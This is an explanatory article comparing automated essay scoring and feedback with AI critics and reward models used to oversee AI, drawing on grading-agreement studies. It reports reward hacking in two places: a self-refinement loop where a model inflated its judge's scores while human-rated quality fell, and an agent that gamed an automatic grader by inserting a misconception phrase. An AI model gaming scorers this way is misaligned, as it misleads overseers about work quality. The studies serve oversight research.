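# What automated essay feedback shows about the limits of AI critics for overseeing AI

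## What are automated essay feedback and AI critics, and why compare them?

Automated essay feedback is software that comments on a piece of student writing, usually with a score. The first essay-grading program dates from the mid-1960s, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, has scored essays by computer since 1999. Researchers distinguish between scoring and feedback. RAND's *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* calls the first "automated essay scoring" and the second "automated writing evaluation". A program or model that gives the grade is a *scorer*, and one that describes flaws in words is a *critic*. Many classroom products contain both.

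In AI safety research, an AI critic is a language model that describes flaws in another AI model's work or in its own. Developers want such critics because people increasingly have to judge AI output that they cannot reliably check without help.

Automated essay feedback and AI critics developed separately, but in both, a writer produces a draft, a machine comments on it, and the writer revises to get better feedback. Schools have done this for decades, with millions of essays. Experiments with AI critics are much more recent, and most are short.

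### Measuring an essay by its features

Li and Ng (2024) print a one-paragraph student essay in *Automated Essay Scoring*. The assignment was to write a letter to a local newspaper about how computers affect people. The student gives three reasons why computers "benifet" people. The second begins "second resson is that it gives people entertainment, such as myspace, you twitter", adds that there are websites for television and music, then repeats that computers give you entertainment. The essay deserves a 3 on a scale of 1 to 6.

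Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page coined the words *trin* and *prox*. A trin is a quality that matters in itself to a human reader, such as apt word choice. A prox is something that a computer can measure and that tends to accompany the trin, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. Trins are hard to measure, so the program used proxes in their place. Later developers mostly speak of "features", but the plain English word for a prox is *proxy*.

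The method was simple. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program took thirty measurements from each. A multiple regression, which is a statistical search for the best-fitting weights, then combined the measurements so as to predict the teachers' judgments. If every quantity counts standard deviations above or below the average, the result looks like this:

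predicted grade = 0.32 × length in words + 0.30 × spread of word lengths − 0.13 × spelling errors + 27 further terms

The student's passage about entertainment has 46 words, three commas and two misspellings, and its words average about 4.4 letters. The program uses only numbers like these. If the student corrects "resson" and adds another sentence about websites, the predicted grade goes up, other things being equal. But the student still hasn't explained how computers improve anyone's access to entertainment, which is the passage's actual weakness. Page himself said that the programs also largely ignored word order.

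Even so, the weighted measurements correlated at .71 with the teachers' judgments, and in a separate check Page found the computer practically indistinguishable from four human judges. But human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week (1995) noted in an article on a later version of the program, so a machine can agree with them by rewarding length. Attali and Burstein (2006) point out in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that a scorer that considers only length agrees with human raters almost as well as they agree with one another, and that such a scorer is clearly not valid. Ben-Simon and Bennett similarly complain in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* that developers chose and weighted features to predict one group of readers' scores, without much theory of what makes writing good.

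A proxy such as essay length can predict quality well when writers aren't aiming at it. Once they know that longer essays score higher, length becomes a weaker predictor of quality. In the extreme case, people have gotten high scores by deliberately writing nonsense.

Comments were harder to automate than scores. Page thought that writing suitable ones would in some cases "tax any system which may be foreseen", and later commercial tools used separate programs for them. *Automated Essay Evaluation* (Burstein, Chodorow and Leacock, 2004) describes ETS's classroom service Criterion as two applications, a scorer named e-rater and a suite of error detectors named Critique. One detector records how often pairs of adjacent words occur in a large body of edited text, then flags pairs in the student's essay that are much rarer than expected. It is designed to catch pairs like "computer are" in the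 sample essay. Other detectors flag repetitive wording and very long or very short sentences, and another labels stretches of text as thesis, main point, support or conclusion.

The second version of e-rater used ten features where Page had used thirty proxes. Attali and Burstein list them:

- four error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style, each of them the logarithm of (errors + 1) divided by the number of words
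- organisation, which is the distance between the essay and a template of an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion
- development, the average length of those parts
- two measures of vocabulary, one for how common the words are and one for how long they are
- two comparisons between the essay's words and those of already graded essays on the same topic

The score is a weighted average of the ten features, rescaled to match the average and spread of a human rater's scores. Organisation and development carried the most weight, while the two topic comparisons together carried only about 15%. The sample essay has an introduction, three reasons and a conclusion, so it would probably score fairly well on organisation. Li and Ng fault it because the ideas within each reason barely connect, which none of the ten features measures.

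Criterion's comments and its score come partly from the same error counts, so a student who clears the flags raises the score directly, even if the flags were wrong. Lim and Kahng, reviewing Criterion, mention frequent reports of false error flags. They also note that e-rater processed 5.8 million pieces of writing in 2010.

### Giving a language model the rubric

During the 2010s, researchers replaced hand-made formulas first with machine learning over larger sets of features and then with neural networks, which learn their own representation of an essay from graded examples. A person can now give a large language model an essay and a rubric (the written description of what each score requires) and ask for a grade.

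Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, did this with about 1,500 essays from Estonia's national trial exams. The rubric has nine criteria, from the title and introduction to punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points. The model received the instructions and the essay, but no graded examples, and returned brief reasoning and a score.

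For the essay on computers, output of this kind would ideally resemble Li and Ng's own explanation for the 3: the student takes a position but does not elaborate it, uses "So as you can see" three times as a transition, and does not make clear what the newspaper should do. Unlike a list of flagged word pairs, this explanation identifies the missing argument, so a student could act on it. Language models can already produce plausible explanations like this. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) studied academic English by graduate students writing in a second language. It reports that the models' scores were typically within one point of human scores on a ten-point scale, and that their comments identified more problems than the human assessors' comments did.

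It is unclear whether language models still rely on proxies when they score essays. In a feature-based system, anyone with access can print the list of features and their weights. A language model has no such list, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside 25 small open models as these graded English test responses. They found internal directions that corresponded to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, at least for the longer tasks, and then pushed the models' internal states along them. If the criteria worked as separate controls, a push along "grammar" should help an essay with damaged grammar more than a push along "vocabulary" does. The advantage was about 2% of the effect. The models had not been tuned to follow instructions, and the largest had about ten billion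 parameters, so a commercial scorer may behave differently. Still, when a model gives an essay separate marks for several criteria, those marks may come from something closer to one overall impression.

Testing companies know about the problem. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test confines each feature that comes from a language model to one component of the score, so that its influence can be traced. The research literature has its own bias. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, a review of 46 studies by Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, found many traits of style and rhetoric but few that concern reasoning, which is surprising for research on argumentative essays.

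### What a critique is for when the writer is an AI

A *judge* is a person or model that decides how good a piece of work is, with or without a critic's help. In a classroom the judge is normally the teacher, who can read the whole essay and knows more about writing than the student does. AI safety researchers worry about cases where the judge lacks these advantages. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

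Human judging alone becomes unreliable before that point. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that people struggle to find every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on their ratings may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the errors they systematically miss. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects the same of AI-generated research, where optimisation pressure would leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

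Developers can use AI critiques at two points. One is during human evaluation, when a judge reads the work and a list of alleged flaws before deciding. In OpenAI's experiments, people found more flaws with critiques than without them. Critics also invent problems, but the judge can check each comment and reject it if it is wrong.

The other use sends the critique to the model that did the work. In the simplest version, the model only revises its answer, much as a student revises a marked-up draft. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) also uses critiques for training. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, the stronger model revises it, and critiques of this kind are then used to train the stronger model. The cycle repeats because the changed model makes new mistakes that need new critiques. Misleading critiques could leave the stronger model worse off than no critique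 at all, so the method filters critiques before training.

Developers can also train the critic. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one model criticises another's answer, and the second model refines it in response. Rewarding the critic only for the correctness of the refined answers did not produce a good critic, because telling right answers from wrong ones and giving useful advice are different skills that can conflict in training, a problem teachers of writing may recognise.

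Other methods reduce the judgment to a number. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists several, including rubrics that help a model assign a numerical reward to an answer. A model that supplies such rewards in training is a *reward model*, which is effectively a scorer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) connects reward models to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

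These scorers also rely on proxies. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on small edits, some of which changed only the wording while others changed what the text claimed. A good judge ignores the first kind and reacts to the second. At a matched level of consistency, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to meaningful ones. High consistency was therefore no sign that a judge had noticed a change in the text's claims.

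### How the two cases line up

The classroom version of the loop can look much like AI training. In Project Topeka, which Digital Promise (2023) analysed, students submitted a draft and instantly received machine scores on four dimensions, with comments on how to improve and resubmit for a better score. Newer tools focus their comments on substance. For example, *eRevise+RF*, which Liu, Litman and colleagues (2025) tried with 406 students, comments on the use of evidence and then assesses whether the revision responded to the feedback.

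| | Classroom | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Student | AI model that produces an answer, a summary or code |
| Critic | Essay tool's comments | Language model's critiques |
| Scorer | Essay tool's score | Reward model or other model that returns a number |
| Judge | Teacher or exam rater | Human overseer, sometimes a weaker model |
| Revision | Next draft | Rewritten answer, or a retrained model |
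| Real goal | Good writing on a new task, without the tool | Good behaviour outside training |
| Evidence available | Agreement with teachers, learning gains, convergence, gaming, use of comments | Critique-assisted judging, revision and training with critiques |

Nearly all the evidence on what happens to writers over months comes from the classroom column: whether they improve on new tasks, whether their essays drift toward the same features (*convergence*), whether they raise scores without raising quality (*gaming*), and which comments they act on. Evidence on whether a critique helps someone judge work that is hard to check comes from the AI column. The two columns are least alike in the row for the judge, because a teacher can usually recognize a bad essay but a human overseer may be unable to recognize a bad proof.

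No published study appears to have given students and AI models feedback from the same critic and compared how their work changed. Applying findings about one group to the other therefore relies on analogy.

Some work falls between the columns. RAND tested one set of AI grading methods on persuasive essays and on benchmarks from other domains. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026) describes a method by Nair and colleagues that tunes writing feedback based on how AI models, standing in for students, revise in response. The writing in the student column is also changing. Hao (2026) notes in *AI-assisted Writing* that many people now draft and revise with generative AI, which challenges existing automated scoring systems.

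Two experiments come closer. In *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, Condor and Pardos trained an AI agent to revise students' short science answers until an automatic grader rated them highly. The grader agreed well with human raters (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the agent could add only unhelpful phrases, it settled on "sound is more dense", a typical student misunderstanding. It often inserted the phrase more than once, and the grader gave the answers higher ratings for it.

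In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays five times each, using scores and written feedback from a second copy of the same model. Human raters graded every version separately with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores climbed well above the human ones, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of the model, which graded each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, stayed close to the human raters, so the gap came from the repeated loop and not simply from using a model as judge. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and it became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different amounts of the history. Both models are now old. The experiment also had no students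 revising the same essays for the same judge, so it cannot show whether their revisions would have produced a similar gap.

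## How far do automated scorers agree with teachers?

The usual test of an automated scorer is whether it gives the same marks as a teacher. *Exact agreement* is the share of essays that get the same mark from both. *Agreement within one point* also counts essays whose marks differ by one point. Both measures can make a useless scorer look good.

Suppose teachers mark 100 essays on a scale of 1 to 6 and give 10 twos, 80 threes and 10 fours. A machine gives every essay a three. Its exact agreement is 80% and its agreement within one point is 100%, even though it hasn't distinguished between any of the essays.

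*Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for this. It compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that would result from dealing the machine's marks out to the essays at random:

kappa = 1 − (sum of w × O) ÷ (sum of w × E)

The sums run over every possible pair of marks, with *i* as the teacher's mark and *j* as the machine's:

- O is the number of essays that received that pair of marks
- E is the number expected by chance, which is (essays the teachers marked *i*) × (essays the machine marked *j*) ÷ (all essays)
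- w is the penalty for the disagreement, (*i* − *j*)² ÷ (*k* − 1)², where *k* is the number of marks on the scale

A two-point disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the example, the machine is one point off on 20 essays. The divisor (*k* − 1)² cancels because it is the same in both sums, so the observed disagreement counts as 20. The machine's marks are all threes, so shuffling them at random changes nothing, and the expected disagreement is also 20. Kappa is 1 − 20/20 = 0.

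Two other imaginary machines, marking the same essays, show what else kappa responds to:

| Machine | Exact agreement | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every essay a three | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Finds half the twos and half the fours, calls the rest threes, and marks five threes as twos and five as fours | 80% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Puts every essay in the right order but marks each one a point too low | 0% | 100% | 0.29 |

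With some algebra, the same formula becomes:

kappa = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of teachers' marks + variance of machine's marks + (difference between the two averages)²)

Covariance measures how far the two sets of marks rise and fall together, and variance measures how spread out each set is. So a machine's kappa falls if it ranks the essays differently from the teachers, if it is harsher or more lenient on average, or if its marks are more or less spread out than theirs. A school can correct constant harshness by adding points, and it can stretch marks that are too close together, much as e-rater's developers rescaled its scores to match human ones. Neither adjustment corrects a bad ranking.

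### Results for current language models

Scorers trained on marked essays can agree well with people, though they often need hundreds of marked essays for each question. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, mention a scorer from a 2024 experiment that reached a kappa of 0.76 with human experts. A general language model can score essays without being trained on marked ones.

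Tamara Tate's team at the University of California, Irvine, ran an early test of ChatGPT as an essay scorer, which The Hechinger Report described in 2024. ChatGPT scored about 1,800 school essays on a six-point scale. It came within one point of the human mark for 89% of essays in one batch, 83% in another and 76% in a batch of history essays. It gave exactly the same mark as the human only about 40% of the time, while two human raters matched exactly about half the time. The average marks from ChatGPT and the humans did not differ, so ChatGPT could have estimated a whole school's average while misjudging many of its students.

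More recent results vary widely. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nearly 40,000 essays from three public collections. The best was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. On 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, its overall marks agreed with the human marks at a kappa of 0.60 and matched them exactly 47% of the time. The 405-billion-parameter version reached 0.59, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B reached 0.30.

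Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) got lower figures from six GPT and Llama models in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Two human raters marked each of 3,352 school essays, with a kappa of 0.72 between them. No model's kappa with either rater was above 0.30. On another 1,917 essays, by university students learning English, the best model reached 0.34.

Some of that gap would be easy to close. On one of the school assignments, Llama 3's marks had a correlation of 0.57 with the first rater's but a kappa of only 0.30. Correlation, unlike kappa, isn't affected by consistent harshness or differences in spread. Rescaling Llama 3's marks to match the rater's average and spread would raise kappa to about 0.57, still well short of the 0.72 between the humans.

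The two studies used different essays, model versions and instructions, so it is hard to say why one found twice the agreement of the other. Instructions clearly affect agreement. Kucia and colleagues found that giving their best model the full rubric, instead of just the scale, raised its kappa for overall marks from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24 when the model marked six separate traits.

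Neither study included the strongest commercial models. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a project led from Cambridge, did. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had submitted for formal assessment. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays, kept the best one for each model, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average. They then compared the result with the official marks:

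| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap, out of 100 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 points | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 points | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 points | 0.33 |

The essays are graded in five bands, from First to Fail. According to OpRaise, Cambridge's kappa is close to what one would expect between two human markers, but the other two universities' kappas are lower. Rescaling the marks would probably not help much, because the models and the markers disagreed mostly about which essays were better. The correlation between the human and AI rankings was 0.65 at Cambridge, 0.50 at Nottingham and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan, only a little higher than the kappas.

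The differences between universities should also make buyers cautious, because a vendor could honestly advertise the Cambridge result to a university where the same system would put two-thirds of essays in a different band from the one the university's own markers would choose.

### Harsh on grammar, lenient on content

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reported on an experiment with 50 first-year bioscience essays. The underlying paper is more complicated than the headline. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark the essays on seven criteria, in four setups. Human markers gave an average of 66.1 out of 100.

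When the models received only an essay and the rubric, GPT-5.1's average mark was 3.6 points below the human average, and ChatGPT-4o's was not significantly different from the human average. When they marked all the essays one after another in a single conversation, both averages were about 7 points too high. Giving the models examples of human marks, with or without the markers' comments, reduced the excess to between 2 and 5 points. The same model can therefore mark lower or higher than humans depending on how someone uses it.

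Other evidence suggests the opposite of the headline. In a letter that The Hechinger Report printed below its article, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS reported that GPT-4o scored more than 12,000 school essays an average of 0.9 points lower than humans did.

The pattern is somewhat clearer for individual traits. One of the collections in Kucia and colleagues' study has separate marks, from 1 to 5, for essays by students learning English. With short instructions, the best model was too harsh on all six traits, but by very different amounts:

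| Trait | Model's average minus human average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 |
| Conventions, such as punctuation | −1.05 | 0.22 |

In a separate collection, the same model's scores were half a point too low for language and slightly too high for content, by 0.18 points. Kay and colleagues found more extreme errors. ChatGPT-4o marked content 16 points too high in one setup and presentation 8 points too low in another.

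Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays on which humans and models disagreed most. Essays with top human marks often contained small spelling or punctuation errors, which the human raters had overlooked but the models criticised and took marks off for. Humans gave very low marks to short essays with little support for their claims, while models gave them higher marks and often noted that the essay had at least addressed the question. Li and Ng's sample essay about computers has both misspellings and thin reasoning, so a model's errors on it might partly cancel out in the overall mark.

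The models may have been harsh on grammar because Kucia and colleagues did not tell them that the writers were learning English, or how old the writers were. Human raters adjust their expectations when they know such things, and a model without that information may compare everyone with a fluent native speaker. If so, adding a sentence about the students to the instructions might remove some of the bias, though Kucia and colleagues did not test this.

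A school can also measure the bias and subtract it. Kucia and colleagues tested how many human-marked essays this would take, starting with five and adding five at a time. At each step they drew 10,000 random resamples and checked whether the 95% confidence interval for the model's average error excluded zero. Five essays were enough for grammar and conventions. For overall marks with the full rubric, the same model needed 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other.

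The larger numbers are good news, because the average error there was only 0.05 points and hardly needed correcting. The smaller number is optimistic, because intervals from five essays are unreliable and a procedure that keeps checking until it succeeds will sometimes stop by chance. A few dozen essays should still reveal a grammar bias of a full point, but they would not show which students' essays the model had scored wrongly.

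### Marks squeezed toward the middle

Language models also tend to avoid very high and very low marks. In Tate's study, ChatGPT mostly gave marks between 2 and 5, while humans gave 1s and 6s far more often. The models in Mathew and colleagues' study mostly did the same.

OpRaise measured how much the AI marks bunched together, using a ratio where 1.0 means they are as spread out as the human marks. The results ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. The researchers had anticipated this, so some of their instructions told the models how marks are normally distributed, and some also told them to avoid bunching, but even the best instructions left the marks compressed. On average, the AI marks were several points lower than the human marks for essays that humans had marked at 75, and several points higher for essays they had marked at 50.

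Kay and colleagues found a stronger tendency for models to mark weak essays higher than humans do and strong essays lower. By their estimate, a model would give an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points more and an essay with a human mark of 80 about 13 points less, so the two would receive roughly 66 and 67. A student who uses ChatGPT to check a draft before submitting it would learn almost nothing from such a mark.

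Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker, including a human one. Some essays get an 80 because they are excellent, and others because the marker was in a generous mood. A second marker won't repeat that generosity, so essays that first got an 80 will get lower marks on average the second time. Essays with very low first marks will likewise get higher ones on average. This effect, regression to the mean, was probably strong in the bioscience study, which had one human mark per essay and deliberately picked essays across the range of those marks.

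Comparing the spread of the two sets of marks is a better test, but random human error affects that too, because it makes human marks vary more than the quality of the essays does. If two equally good markers make independent errors and their marks correlate at 0.72, as in Mathew and colleagues' school essays, a marker with no random error would give marks with about √0.72, or 0.85, times the spread of theirs. Random human error might therefore explain a ratio of 0.82 without any fault in the scorer, but a ratio of 0.47 would be hard to explain this way unless the human markers barely agreed with each other.

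An AI model's marks can vary almost as widely as humans' marks. With the full rubric, the best model in Kucia and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 0.91 for overall marks, against 1.01 for humans. Its grammar marks were more compressed, with a standard deviation of 0.37 against 0.69.

### When the teacher may be wrong

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that teachers also disagree with each other, so a gap between machine and teacher may be the teacher's error. This is often true of a single essay. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) reviews why teachers disagree. They get tired and have biases, and their cultural and political backgrounds influence their marking. No rubric can anticipate everything a student might write, so two careful readers can give different marks using the same one. Marking separate traits is also harder than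 giving one overall mark.

When raters disagree, researchers usually average their marks and treat the result as the correct one. Averaging reduces random error, but it also discards information about how much the raters disagreed. Suppose three raters give one essay 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 3 and 5, so that both average 3. The raters agree that the first essay is mediocre, while the second may be a daring argument that one rater found brilliant and another found absurd. A scorer that learns from the averages treats the two essays as equivalent and gets full credit for giving either a 3.

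Gaudeau proposes training scorers on each rater's marks separately, so that a system could report how much human raters would probably disagree and a teacher could check the doubtful cases. This is a plan for a doctoral thesis, so there are no results yet. The data do exist, because four of the five public English collections with trait marks that Gaudeau found include the individual raters' marks.

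Human error is a weaker explanation for the overall statistics. Both human raters of Mathew and colleagues' school essays could have been tired or biased, yet they agreed with each other far more than any model agreed with either of them. Random error also can't explain why a model is consistently a full point harsher on grammar. The human raters may all be too lenient about grammar, but that is a dispute about what the marks should reward, which an agreement statistic can't settle.

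When each essay has only one human mark, it is harder to rule out inconsistent human marking as a cause of low agreement. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus of several markers would have been a better standard for their comparison. OpRaise used official marks that had been through each university's moderation process, but it had no second independent human mark for the same essays. Instead, it compared its results with the agreement normally expected between markers. The low agreement at Manchester Metropolitan could therefore partly reflect less consistent human marking there.

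Machines mark more consistently than tired teachers. OpRaise had each model re-mark 100 essays over five days. Gemini repeated its own mark exactly 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%, which few human markers could match. But this consistency only shows *reliability*, meaning that repeated measurements give the same result. A machine that gives every essay a three is perfectly reliable, but its marks are worthless because they lack *validity*, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to measure.

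Agreement between models does not prove that their scores are valid either. In the same study, the three models agreed with each other more than with the human markers, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair. Averaging several human raters helps because their random errors tend to cancel, but averaging the models did not remove their shared tendency toward middling marks.

The AI scorers also responded to the same features of style. AI marks rose slightly with vocabulary range, essay length, sentence complexity and the number of connections between ideas, while human marks had almost no relationship with any of these. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), described this as rewarding "style over substance".

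That description does not fit every kind of essay. For the American school essays in Kucia and colleagues' study, human marks correlated with length at 0.71, while the best model's marks did so at only 0.47. The humans therefore relied more than the model on length, or on something that goes with it. Perhaps length is a better sign of effort and development in a 12-year-old's essay than in an undergraduate's, because undergraduates all write to a similar word limit.

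### What teachers and models comment on

Marks are easier to compare than comments, because comments have no standard measure of agreement like kappa. Researchers ask people to rate comments against a list of desirable qualities. In a 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and 16 trained educators commented on 200 essays by students in grades 6 to 12. The educators did better at giving clear directions, being accurate, choosing the most important problems and keeping a supportive tone. GPT-3.5 did better at tying its comments to the marking criteria. The differences were modest, and most of the educators had taught writing for over 15 years, so an ordinary teacher with 150 essays to mark might not have done better than the model.

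Models tend to comment on more aspects of a student's work than teachers do. Dai and colleagues, also in 2024, compared GPT-4 with instructors on 103 project proposals from a postgraduate data science course. The instructors often left out some of the marking rubric's five aspects. When GPT-4 commented on an aspect that the instructor had not mentioned, a human assessor approved of the comment 90% of the time. A comparison that treated the instructor's comments as the complete list of flaws would have counted all of these additional comments as mistakes. GPT-4's judgments agreed well with the instructors' on whether the topic was appropriate, but poorly on the other four aspects, which included novelty and business benefits.

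A model that comments on more problems can also raise false alarms. In an experiment by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now old, looked for three types of error in 52 student programs. They often caught nearly all the real errors, but at least 56% of their alarms were false. In Mathew and colleagues' more recent study, the models' extra criticisms were mostly accurate, but they pointed out spelling mistakes that the human raters had judged too minor to matter. The models' comments did at least match their marks, with more criticism for essays they marked low and more praise for those they marked high.

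Newer models do better when compared with less experienced humans. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants comment on 90 student answers. The answers explained in plain English what a short piece of code does, so they were much shorter than essays. Three researchers rated the comments on whether they acknowledged what was right, found a flaw, suggested a next step, avoided giving away the answer and used a suitable tone. The model's comments were rated higher on average, although one teaching assistant often wrote the best comment. When a language model did the rating, it rated the AI-written comments higher than the researchers had.

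For university essays, OpRaise found that human comments averaged 100 to 200 words and AI comments were three to eight times longer. When the researchers made the comments the same length, students and staff in focus groups struggled to tell which was which. They also disagreed about which was better. Some liked the extra detail, and others thought it would put them off.

### The same essay from a different student

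A good teacher might comment differently on the same essay depending on who wrote it, for example by using simpler language for a beginner in English. But a model may also make assumptions about a student that have nothing to do with the work. Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford tested whether models do this in 2026, according to The Hechinger Report. They asked four AI models for feedback on 600 argumentative essays by middle school students. Then they submitted each essay 12 more times, each time with a different description of the writer, such as Black or white, male or female, motivated or unmotivated, or having a learning disability. Since the essay stayed the same, consistent changes in the comments had to come from the description.

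All four models changed their comments in similar ways:

- Essays by supposedly Black students got more praise and encouragement, sometimes with an emphasis on leadership or power.
- Essays by supposedly Hispanic students or English learners got more corrections of grammar and "proper" English.
- Essays by supposedly white students got more comments on argument, evidence and clarity.
- Supposedly female students got more affectionate comments, with more use of "I".
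- Supposedly unmotivated students got cheerful encouragement, while motivated or high-achieving ones got direct criticism.

The researchers call the excess praise "positive feedback bias" and the missing criticism "feedback withholding bias". They worry that students who hear less about their arguments have less chance to improve them. The experiment compared comments and did not follow students, so it does not show how much this affects their writing. The differences are hard to notice in a single comment and become obvious only across hundreds of essays. A teacher who checks each comment before passing it on, as Tan recommends, might therefore approve every one and miss the pattern.

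Tan suspects that the models learned these habits from human writing, since teachers also soften their criticism for some groups of students. Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a chatbot, but an AI tool could use the records of language status and past achievement that school software often holds.

Leaving out information about the student may not be enough to prevent bias. In Johnson and Zhang's ETS test, GPT-4o gave essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students significantly lower marks than human raters did. The model could also predict a writer's race or ethnicity from the essay more accurately than it could predict the essay's mark.

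## Do students learn to write better, or only improve the draft in hand?

How closely a scorer agrees with teachers doesn't show whether it helps students. It could agree perfectly and teach students nothing, or disagree often and still help, for example by getting students to write more. In *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020) therefore argue for judging the software by whether students' results improve rather than by whether it can imitate a teacher.

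*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (Scherer, Graham and Busse, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of automated feedback, covering secondary and university students and five European languages. Students who received automated feedback outperformed the comparison groups by an average effect size of 0.36.

### What an effect size of 0.36 means

An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores, usually the standard deviation. It lets researchers combine studies that used different marking scales.

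Imagine two classes of 20 students. One class uses a feedback tool all year and the other doesn't. Both classes write one essay in September and another in June, each time without the tool. A teacher marks the essays out of 100, and the marks have a standard deviation of 10.

| | September average | June average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class with the tool | 52 | 64 | 12 |
| Class without the tool | 50 | 60 | 10 |

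These numbers can produce three different effect sizes:

- comparing the two classes in June: (64 − 60) ÷ 10 = 0.4
- comparing their gains: (12 − 10) ÷ 10 = 0.2
- comparing the class that used the tool with itself in September: (64 − 52) ÷ 10 = 1.2

The fairest figure is 0.2, because it accounts for the two-point lead that the class with the tool already had in September. The 1.2 is misleading because the other class gained 10 points from a year of ordinary teaching, so most of the 12 points that the class with the tool gained probably did not come from the tool.

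Researchers usually report effect sizes as *d* or *g*. Small samples tend to exaggerate *d*, and *g* corrects for this:

g = d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (number of students − 2) − 1))

With 40 students, the correction is only about 2%.

If marks follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average student with feedback would score higher than about 64% of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

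### Revision, transfer and persistence

"Better writing" could mean several things. Suppose the student who wrote that computers "benifet" people gets automated feedback on the letter:

- *Revision* means that the next draft of the same letter is better.
- *Transfer* means that the student writes a better letter on a new topic without the tool.
- *Persistence* means that the student still writes better some time after the feedback has stopped.

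A student can accept the tool's spelling of "benefit", submit a better draft and misspell the word again the next week. Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer (2023), in *Automated feedback and writing*, therefore count a good revision as improved performance, and as learning only if the improvement transfers to new writing.

Scherer and colleagues did not find the pattern that a sceptic might expect, in which software teaches students to polish their sentences and nothing else:

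| | Soon after the feedback | At a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features, such as grammar and spelling | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deeper features, such as structure, content and coherence | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The improvement lasted in deeper features but disappeared in surface features. Perhaps a tool that flags every misspelling does the proofreading for students, who must do it themselves once the tool is gone. Students who have learned to organise an argument can still do so without the tool.

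The rise in the average from 0.31 to 0.54 does not establish that students kept improving after the feedback ended. The later average can include only the studies that tested students again, and those studies may differ from the rest. If researchers were more likely to follow up on longer or better courses, the average could rise without any student improving between the two tests. How much weight to give the 0.54 depends on how many of the 33 studies contributed to it and how they taught writing.

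Scherer and colleagues also found only small transfer to new writing tasks, which would be surprising if students had made large, lasting improvements in structure and content. The two findings could both be true if the later tests resembled the tasks the students had practised.

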